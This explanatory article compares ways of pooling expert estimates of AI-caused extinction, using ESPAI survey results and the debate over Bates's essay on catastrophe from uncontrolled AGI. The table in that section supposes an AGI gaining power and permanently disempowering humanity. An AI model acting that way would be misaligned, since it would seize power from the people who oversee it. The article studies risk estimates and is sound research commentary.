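# Combining expert probabilities of AI catastrophe: missing answers, don't-knows and extreme disagreement

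## From many expert answers to one figure

AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. There are no past cases to count, so any figure for this risk has to rely heavily on their judgment. Researchers collect these estimates in surveys and forecasting tournaments, then combine them into a headline figure, the single probability that journalists and policymakers quote. Statisticians call this aggregation or pooling. Experts disagree so widely that the choice of pooling rule can change the headline figure more than tenfold.

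One question in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran among authors at leading AI conferences and journals, was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both figures correctly summarise the same answers, but the mean is more than three times the median, so a single figure for "what experts think" depends heavily on which summary is used.

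The mean is higher than the median because the answers are lopsided. Half of them lie between 0% and 5%, and the other half stretch up to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found that the middle 90% of the same answers ran from 0% to 70%. Nobody can answer below zero, so the outliers are all on the high side and pull the mean up. The same thing happens with dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts named the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing. The median was 2040 and the mean 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none before 2012.

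The median and mean differ little when answers are close together. Kauk also put the ESPAI question, word for word, to 241 large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots). Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%.

### How researchers collect the probabilities

A mass survey goes to everyone on a long list, such as all recent authors at a set of conferences. It reaches a broad range of people in a profession, but most respondents have little practice in forecasting and spend only minutes on their answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had an estimated completion time of around 15 minutes. In the introduction, AI Impacts acknowledged that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainties, but still asked for "current best guesses".

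A small survey of specialists gives up breadth to get better-informed answers. The organisers invite a few dozen or a few hundred people they consider well informed, often the attendees of a particular conference. Each answer then has more effect on the result. The choice of whom to invite also matters more, because people who work on a risk for a living have usually decided already that it is serious.

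In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions over weeks or months, write down their reasons, read other people's and revise their forecasts. The best-known example on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute tends to report such groups side by side. For example, its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of the median expert and the median superforecaster.

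The form of the answer also matters. ESPAI respondents typed in a number, so they could enter 0.001%, but other surveys offer ranges to tick. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a debate at Harvard University whose organisers adapted the ESPAI question to use ranges. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40% to 60% range. The organisers calculated a mean of 50.5% by treating each answer as the midpoint of its range. This does little harm in the middle of the scale but more at the bottom, where a range of, say, 0% to 10% would include both someone who means 8% and someone who means one in a million.

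### Ways an answer can be missing

Every pooling rule combines only the answers that experts gave. Survey researchers have separate names for the several reasons an answer can be missing.

Unit nonresponse means that an invited person does not take the survey at all. It is usually the largest gap by far. In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) maintains the standard scheme for sorting such cases, which separates people who refuse or break off from people the researchers never managed to contact (University of Michigan, *DMSS LL Disposition Codes and Outcome Rates*, 2025). A low response rate is a reason to look for bias, but AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* points out that the rate alone cannot establish whether a survey has nonresponse error, or how much. That depends on whether the absent people would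 have answered differently.

Item nonresponse, where a participant takes the survey but leaves a particular question unanswered, was rare in ESPAI. Over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the survey report.

Respondents who never saw a question are easily mistaken for people who skipped it. ESPAI had 2,778 respondents in 2023 but only 1,321 answers to the question above, because AI Impacts showed that wording to a random share of respondents and gave the others one of two similar wordings. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods treats reading this gap as skipped answers as a common mistake. Random assignment makes the sample smaller but doesn't bias it toward either side.

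A don't-know is an answer saying that the respondent has no estimate. The questionnaire may offer it as an option, or the respondent may write it in. A refusal is a deliberate decision not to give a probability, often because the person rejects the question. Within a completed interview, the AAPOR scheme counts both as item nonresponse. People can also refuse an entire survey, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Appendix D3-A* applies the word "refusal" to eligible people who do so. A researcher who thinks extinction probabilities are meaningless might therefore be counted as unit nonresponse after deleting the invitation, or as item nonresponse after answering everything except the extinction question.

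The combined figure also depends on how researchers handle answers that aren't plain numbers. Grace and colleagues removed non-numerical replies to numerical questions unless the meaning was unambiguous, which makes "no idea" indistinguishable from a blank. They also changed "<20" to 20, turning an upper limit into a point estimate. On questions about dates, they replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years, so it counted as an extreme answer, whereas Müller and Bostrom had provided a box for "never" and left those answers out of their averages.

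### Probability, odds and log-odds

A probability *p* is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%. The odds of the event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. For rare events, odds and probability are almost equal, so a probability of 1% gives odds of 0.0101. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

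Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Any base works, as long as the conversion back uses the same one. Base ten is convenient here because each step of 1 multiplies the odds by ten. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds, and one in a million has log-odds of almost exactly −6.

Moving to log-odds changes which answers count as far apart. On the percentage scale, 1% and 0.0001% are less than one point apart, while 50% and 90% are forty points apart. In base-10 log-odds, the first pair is about four units apart and the second pair less than one.

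### The three formulas

Suppose *n* people give the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If the number of answers is even, the median is halfway between the two middle answers.

For the mean of probabilities, add the answers and divide by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the geometric mean of odds, convert each answer to log-odds, average those, and convert the average back to a probability:

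L = [log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + log(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))] / n

pooled probability = 10^L / (1 + 10^L)

The geometric mean of odds gets its name from multiplying all *n* odds together and taking the *n*-th root. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result, with numbers that are easier to work with.

### Nine answers worked by hand

Imagine nine experts whose answers run from one in a million to 90%. The spread is wide but not absurd for this subject.

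| Answer | Odds | Log-odds (base ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | −6.000 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.000 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.000 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −1.996 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.279 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.954 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.602 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.000 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +0.954 |

The median is the fifth answer, 5%.

The nine probabilities add up to 176.1%, so their mean is 19.6%. The two highest answers make up about four fifths of the total, while the five lowest together make up less than a twentieth.

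The geometric mean of odds comes from averaging the log-odds in the right-hand column. The entries for 10% and 90% cancel, the entry for 50% adds nothing, and the sum is −16.877. Dividing by nine gives average log-odds of −1.875. Ten to the power −1.875 is 0.0133, or odds of about 1 to 75. Dividing 0.0133 by 1.0133 gives a probability of 1.3%. Most of the sum comes from the three lowest answers, which contribute −13.

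The same nine people's answers have produced figures of 5%, 19.6% and 1.3%, the largest about fifteen times the smallest. The figures differ this much because the experts disagree so widely. If three experts said 20%, 30% and 40%, the median and mean would both be 30% and the geometric mean of odds would be 29.3%, so the choice of rule would hardly matter.

Changing one answer at a time shows the differences more clearly. If the most sceptical expert said one in a billion instead of one in a million, the median would stay at 5% and the mean at 19.6%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.3% to 0.6%. If the most worried expert said 99% instead of 90%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would rise to 20.6% and the geometric mean of odds to 1.7%.

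The third formula fails for an answer of exactly 0%, because zero has no logarithm, and for an answer of exactly 100%, because calculating the odds would mean dividing by zero. ESPAI respondents gave both answers. To take the geometric mean of odds, an analyst must first replace them with a chosen limit, which is called clipping. The choice of limit can change the result a good deal. If the lowest of the nine answers had been 0%, clipping it to one in a million would give a combined figure of 1.3%, and clipping it to one in a billion would give 0.6%.

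Missing answers move the result as well. The table below shows what happens if one of the nine experts leaves the question blank.

| Rule | All nine answer | The 0.0001% answer is missing | The 90% answer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Mean of probabilities | 19.6% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 4.2% | 0.6% |

With only nine people, a single blank is a large loss, though it would make little difference in a survey of a thousand. In a survey of any size, the published figure comes out too high if sceptics stay silent more often than worried people do, and too low if the reverse is true.

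### Four positions on what to publish

Researchers and critics hold four main positions on what to do with answers like these. Some would use the median, the middle answer, as the headline figure. Some would take the mean of the probabilities, which counts every answer equally on the ordinary percentage scale. Some would take the geometric mean of odds, which also counts every answer equally, but on the log-odds scale, where one in a thousand and one in a million are far apart. Others, including Shendruk (2026), would publish no single figure. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk objects that "p(doom)", the AI industry's nickname for the probability of extinction by AI, has no data behind it.

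## The case for the median

The first reason to publish the median is that it assumes little, since it only describes the middle respondent's answer. Nobody can yet check the answers against events, so it may be wiser to report the middle view in a profession than to let a few extreme answers determine the headline figure.

The median depends on how many answers lie above and below it, not on how far away they are. If 100 of the people who answered 10% to ESPAI's best-known extinction question had typed 100 by mistake, the mean would have risen from 16.2% to 23%. The median would have stayed at 5%, because those 100 people were already above it.

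Some survey answers are careless. On ESPAI's questions about when AI will reach various milestones, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 participants because the stated chance of success fell as more time passed, which is impossible.

The median also gives people no reason to exaggerate on purpose. Suppose someone believes the risk is 20% and wants the published figure to be closer to that. If the survey reports a mean of 16.2%, entering 100% instead of 20% raises the mean a little. If it reports a median of 5%, the exaggeration has no effect, because 20% is already above the median. This person could move the median only by entering something below 5%, which would push it further from 20%. The same applies to sceptics whose estimates are below the median. A group can still shift the median, however, by taking part in greater numbers.

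The median also avoids the choice between probabilities, odds and log-odds. Converting between them doesn't change the order of the answers, so the same person stays in the middle, and a median probability of 5% is the same as median odds of 1 to 19. (The results can differ slightly when the number of answers is even.) An analyst who uses the median doesn't have to clip answers of 0% or decide whether the gap between 1% and one in a million is tiny or enormous. AI Impacts suspects that many of ESPAI's 0% and 1% entries stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but notes that this is "irrelevant to the median".

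### The three extinction questions

ESPAI is the main source of medians on this subject. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It offered them $50 each and kept the invitation vague about the topic to limit bias in who took part. AI Impacts assigned questions at random to the 2,778 respondents, which kept the survey short and made it possible to measure how much question wording affects the answers.

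About half of the respondents got the best-known extinction question, called the general question here. About a quarter got a loss-of-control question, which gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The rest got a hundred-year question, which adds the words "within the next 100 years" to the general question. The table combines the results that Grace and colleagues published for 2022 and 2023.

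| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% | 19 | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 | – |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% | 29 | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 | 41% |

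The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, and here it is larger than the mean. The interquartile range, the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, is 19 points for the general question. The lower of those two answers must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper one must be between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of respondents therefore gave roughly 20% or more.

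Both medians were the same in 2022 and 2023, and the means moved by about one point at most. The general question got only 149 answers in 2022, so the standard error of its mean (the likely size of the random error) is about 1.8 points, and a change of half a point is well within that. The 2022 survey covered only people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The wider pool in 2023 doesn't seem to have mattered much, since people who had published at those two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample that year.

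A median needs a large sample too. The XPT had far fewer participants than ESPAI. The median AI expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for that median.

Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet in both years the loss-of-control question got the higher mean and twice the median. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one wording. But random assignment should make the groups similar, and the 2023 gap of 3.2 points between the means is more than two and a half times its standard error. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

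The median does not protect against errors caused by a question's wording, because the wording affects everyone who reads it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes ESPAI for how it framed its questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues partly agree. They write that if small changes in framing produce large changes in the answers, even the pooled answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide.

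AI Impacts relies instead on what the versions have in common. The group asked the hundred-year question gave a median answer of 5%, and the risk over all time can't be smaller than the risk over a century. AI Impacts therefore concludes that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more. This conclusion is about what researchers believe, so it would be true even if their beliefs were badly wrong.

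### When the answers must add up to 100%

Almost everyone in the 2023 survey, 2,704 people, also answered a broader question. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can without help do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, for which the survey's example was human extinction.

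The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as on two of the three extinction questions. The mean was 9%, compared with 14.4% to 19.4% on the extinction questions. Nearly all the same people answered both kinds of question, so a difference in who responded can't explain the gap. The content of the questions doesn't explain it well either. "Extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume very advanced AI. If anything, both should have raised the answers.

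The answer format is a more likely explanation. Someone who answers 60% to a single question about extinction has nothing else to fill in, but on the five-outcome question they have to fit everything from "on balance bad" to "extremely good" into the remaining 40%. That is a strong reason to reconsider a high answer, but it hardly matters to someone who was going to say 2% or 5%.

The answers fit this explanation. Only one in ten people put 25% or more on "extremely bad", whereas about a quarter of those who saw the general extinction question gave roughly 20% or more, and one in twenty gave 70% or more. AI Impacts didn't test the same question in both formats, so the effect of the format is an inference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists a format difference, the use of ranges instead of typed numbers, as one possible reason why its Harvard audience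 gave much higher answers than ESPAI's researchers.

A change of format that may have almost halved the mean left the median unchanged, which supporters of the median count in its favour.

A drawback of the median is that the medians for the five-outcome question need not add up to 100%. The means do, because each person's five answers do. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, the medians were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. These add up to 75%, so they can't be used together as a forecast. The last figure is for "extremely bad" outcomes, so surveys of this profession don't always produce a median of 5%.

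It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts counts this among the survey's weaknesses, because some respondents wrote in disasters other than extinction. The 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes is therefore not a median for human extinction, and neither are the medians for questions that combine extinction with disempowerment.

### What a median of 5% leaves out

The most common objection to the median is that it hides the people who are most worried. Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the question, but someone who hears that "the median is 5%" may think researchers broadly agree on about 5%.

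Writers who want to stress the danger often quote that share instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a halt to the race to build AI far beyond human ability, cites the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but not the median. Scientific American reported that half of respondents gave 5% or more on the general question. Both statements are accurate, but they leave very different impressions. AI Impacts doesn't rely on the median alone either, and the abstract of its paper gives only the share who answered 10% or more.

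A share also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the cut-off. Many people answer with round numbers, so "at least 10%" can include far more people than "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results, although their chart counts answers of 10% or higher.

Because respondents tend to give round numbers, the median may hardly change even when many of them change their minds. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. So a fifth gave between 5% and just under 10%, most of them presumably exactly 5%. The median can't move much while the middle answer falls within this group.

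The median seems to have hidden a change in opinion between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

It is less certain that researchers had really become calmer, because the mean answer to the general extinction question barely changed over the same period. Still, the median could not have helped to show whether they had.

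But at the edge of a block, a small change can make the median jump. On the general question, 47% of 1,321 people gave 10% or more, and the median was 5%. If about forty others had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%. On the loss-of-control question, 51% gave 10% or more, so the median was 10%. The difference between the two medians would look dramatic in a headline, but it came from a difference of about four percentage points in the share of people giving 10% or more.

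The median is harder to move down than up. AI Impacts reports that when it combines the three extinction questions, the 45th percentile is 5%, the same as the median, so a modest number of extra sceptics would not have lowered the median.

The median is also unaffected by how extreme a minority's answers are. If everyone who gave 10% or more on the general question had said 90% instead, the mean would be above 42% and nearly half of respondents would be predicting disaster, but the median would still be 5%. Lowering the answers that are already below 5% wouldn't change the median either.

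How serious this is depends on what the headline figure is for. AI Impacts publishes researchers' guesses mainly because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The median is well suited to testing that assumption, because a small group of alarmed researchers can't produce a median of 5% however high their answers are. AI Impacts adds that policymakers have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be in charge. But it calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and advises against acting on the exact numbers.

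A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs the best available estimate of how likely the disaster is. The median's robustness is a much weaker reason to use it for this purpose. Ignoring the size of extreme answers makes sense if they are mistakes or exaggerations, but it throws away information if some of the people who said 50% know something the others don't. We can't tell from ESPAI which is the case, because nobody knows the right answer to its extinction questions.

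### Newer surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", but its blog still listed none at the start of 2026. Researchers have continued to use the 2023 answers as the standard comparison, and Kauk used them as the human benchmark for language models as late as November 2026. The 2023 answers predate most of the recent advances in AI, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

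More recent surveys have asked different questions. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They answered in their own words, and only 3% put existential risks first.

This is consistent with ESPAI, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. ESPAI found something similar when respondents rated how much concern various problems deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

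*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports probabilities from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that 18 each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, and that five would stay above 10% even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks.

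The study behind these figures set a much lower bar for catastrophe than ESPAI did, counting more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Its results therefore can't update ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, even though they look far more alarming and cover only five years.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When respondents to the 2023 ESPAI were asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The two questions differ too much to prove a trend. Support for slowing down also can't be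 converted into a probability, since someone might want a slower pace because of a 2% risk of extinction or because of job losses.

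## The case for averaging the probabilities

Defenders of the mean argue that it is the right figure for anyone who has to act on the experts' answers. They say it follows from ordinary probability theory when you don't know which expert to believe.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. You think one of them is about right but can't tell which, so you give each an even chance. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is the chance under each possibility, multiplied by how likely that possibility is, all added together:

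P(catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.05%

If you were 90% sure that the sceptical expert was the right one, the same calculation would give 2.1%. The rule is therefore a weighted mean, which becomes the plain mean when you have no reason to trust one expert more than another. The geometric mean of odds for these two experts is 1.6%.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains when the argument works. One expert's probabilities must be well calibrated (events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time) and use all the available information. The other experts must add nothing useful, and you must have no idea which expert is the good one, even after seeing the answers.

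The post also points out that mean probabilities stay consistent across related questions. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The mean probability is one third for each event, which adds up to 100%, but the geometric mean of odds gives only 32.5% for each. An analyst could scale these figures up to total 100%, but then the figure for one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

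### Expected losses

The argument matters most when someone has to decide whether to act. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a precaution costing 50 would prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 1 if the sceptical expert is right and 200 if the worried one is. The average is 100.5, so the precaution is worth buying. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds would expect to lose about 16 and would reject it.

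Over many such decisions, that would be expensive. If each expert were right in half of 1,000 similar cases, about 100 disasters would happen. They would cost about 100,000 units, while the precautions would have cost 50,000.

If the sceptic says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the mean falls only from 10.05% to 10%. The geometric mean of odds falls to 0.0016%, and the expected loss based on it drops from 16 units to less than 0.02, even though there is still an even chance that the expert who said 20% is right.

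This reasoning depends on the loss being a fixed amount. If two engineers put the yearly chance of a dam failing at 10% and 0.1%, its expected lifetime is 10 years according to one and 1,000 according to the other, an average of 505 years. Averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05% a year and an expected lifetime of about 20 years. Someone who wants to know how long the dam will last should average the lifetimes. For a single catastrophe with a fixed loss, averaging the expected losses gives the same result as averaging the probabilities.

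*Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) gives another defence of the plain average, based on squared errors. A forecast's squared error is the square of the gap between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no catastrophe, the two experts' squared errors average 0.020, and the error of their mean forecast is 0.010. If there is one, the figures are 0.819 and 0.809. The mean forecast's error is therefore lower than the experts' average error in both cases. The geometric mean of odds has an even lower error if there is no catastrophe, but if there is one, its error is 0.969, which is worse than the 0.819 expected from picking an expert at random.

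That guarantee isn't unique to the mean, though. For these two experts, any forecast between about 9.5% and 14.1% has it too.

### *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*

The choice between the two averages was central to the debate over Bates's widely discussed essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 1.6% if somebody builds AGI. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund whose own central estimate was 15%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later awarded it a $25,000 third prize in its AI Worldviews Contest.

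Bates adapted six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. All six have to happen for the catastrophe to occur. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the overall risk. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The table gives their pooled answers.

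| Step | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| AGI's power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
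| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps (product) | 18.7% |

When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the pooled answer was 23.2%, not far from the product.

Bates argued that multiplying six averages hides how unsure people are about each step. To include this uncertainty, Bates borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about the apparent absence of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another for the second and so on, then multiplies the six. Bates repeated this 5,000 times to get a distribution of possible risks.

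About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. They cluster at the low end because each is the product of the answers at every step, so one low answer keeps the result low even if the others are high. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

The 1.6% headline is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulated risks. Their ordinary mean is 9.65%, and critics argued that this figure, which they rounded to 9.7%, should have been the headline. (The essay's conclusion puts the simple average at "perhaps around 15%", which doesn't match its own simulation.)

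### Where the gap comes from

Most of the gap comes from the simulated risks close to zero. They hardly affect the mean, but on the log-odds scale a single risk of one in a million can cancel out several high ones.

Reading 1.6% as the overall probability of catastrophe is a mistake. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, the overall probability is at least 2.5% (5% × 50%), even if every other world is perfectly safe.

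The order of calculation also matters when answers are pooled by the geometric mean of odds, as they are in the table. Pooling each step and then multiplying gives 18.7%, while multiplying first and then pooling gives 1.6%. Many answers to the individual steps were close to 100%, which raises the pooled log-odds, while many of the products were close to zero, which lowers them. With ordinary means the order hardly matters. Averaging each step and then multiplying gives 9.74%, compared with 9.65% for the reverse order, and the difference comes from random sampling and some missing answers.

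The simulation also lowers both averages by mixing different people's answers. Suppose a sceptic gives 20% for every step and a worried respondent gives 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 26.6%. If the simulation instead draws each step's answer from either person at random, the mean falls to 2.8%, because most of the simulated chains include several of the sceptic's answers.

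Real respondents were less consistent than that, but the effect shows up in the survey.

| How the six steps are combined | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn from different respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some respondents left steps blank, which may explain part of the difference between the rows. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", meaning that it fails if the answer to one step helps predict the answer to another. But the choice of average changes the result by a factor of six or more in both rows, much more than the mixing does.

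A few low answers also have a large effect on the 1.6%. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step raises the geometric mean of odds to about 7%.

The result also depends on the structure of the model. The simulated risks cluster near zero because six things must all go wrong. If the same answers had been about six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same method would have put the risk at 98.4%, and the mean would have been about 90%. Grossi (2025) makes a related point about a different layered model of AI risk in *What are the odds?*, arguing that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should put the probability of disaster higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

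### Rival judgements or possible worlds

The two sides also disagreed about what the list of probabilities represents. Imagine two possible worlds, each with its own risk, as two bags of 1,000 balls, one with a single red ball and the other with 200. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws a ball from it. Each of the 2,000 balls is equally likely to be drawn and 201 are red, so the chance of red is 10.05%. The geometric mean of odds would wrongly give 1.6%.

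If two people take a quick look inside a single bag, one might think 0.1% of the balls are red while the other thinks 20% are. These are rival judgements of the same quantity. The true share might be 3%, and each person may have noticed something the other missed. The law of total probability still applies, but it doesn't directly give the mean, because both people could be wrong.

Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the experts' judgements. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both come down to 25%. Someone who combines their evidence should go down to 10%. If both had started at 10% and gone up to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. In both cases, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are 25%. The post recommends the mean only as a quick rule for people who can't work out where the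 experts' numbers came from.

Critics objected that the 1.6% figure mixes the two readings. Bates describes the simulated risks as worlds, and concludes that we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. On that reading, the overall probability has to be the mean of the simulated risks. The geometric mean of odds would make more sense for rival judgements, but each simulated risk combines answers from six people and so doesn't represent any one person's judgement. An analyst who wants to combine rival judgements should start from each respondent's own total, which gives 2.3%.

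The comparison with alien civilisations doesn't support the headline either. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the average number would be five billion, yet it would be no surprise to find none. That average is misleading because the question is whether there are any other civilisations, not how many. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct answer, a 50% chance that there are none.

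In the discussion that followed, the essay's author expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and said the distribution was the main point. A fund might want one plan for a world with very low risk and another for a world with very high risk, but it couldn't learn this from either average. This is a good reason to find out which world we are in. But the survey asked people for single numbers, so we can't tell whether someone who answered 50% thinks the risk is 50% in every plausible world or thinks it is either 1% or 99%.

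Some people who normally prefer the geometric mean of odds accept the ordinary mean of probabilities when forecasts start from assumptions that can't all be true. They still use the geometric mean when the experts have already weighed the competing arguments. AI risk seems to involve both situations. Two researchers may disagree about whether advanced AI would seek power at all, which is close to starting from incompatible assumptions, or they may agree on that and disagree about how well safety measures will work. A list of percentages doesn't show which kind of disagreement produced it.

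### One expert in ten

The main objection to the mean is that one confident expert can keep it high. If one of ten experts says 100%, the mean can't fall below 10%. It is 10.0001% even if the other nine have looked hard at the question and all say one in a million.

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* gave the example of a lottery where nine people put the chance of winning with random numbers at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain.

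Defenders of averaging reply that 10% is the right answer if the confident expert deserves a tenth of the weight. Giving someone that weight means thinking there is a 10% chance that this person is right and the others are wrong. Anyone who finds the result absurd doesn't believe that, and should use a smaller weight. With a weight of one in a thousand, an expert who says 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points. We know how lotteries work, so the person who says 1 in 10 deserves almost no weight.

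Sometimes the person whose estimate differs from the rest knows something the others don't. Another reader imagined ten people estimating the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine work out how rarely such a sequence would appear by chance and say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same as in the lottery example, but here the tenth person's estimate should get most of the weight.

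An extremely low probability does not have to rest on strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of 20 coin tosses. An expert who knows nothing special about the coin gives any particular sequence of heads and tails a chance of about one in a million. Another expert who gives one sequence a 10% chance is implicitly claiming special knowledge.

The mean limits how much one respondent can change the result. In a survey with 1,321 answers, such as ESPAI's general extinction question, a single respondent can't move it by more than 0.08 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit, because one answer close enough to zero can pull it arbitrarily close to zero.

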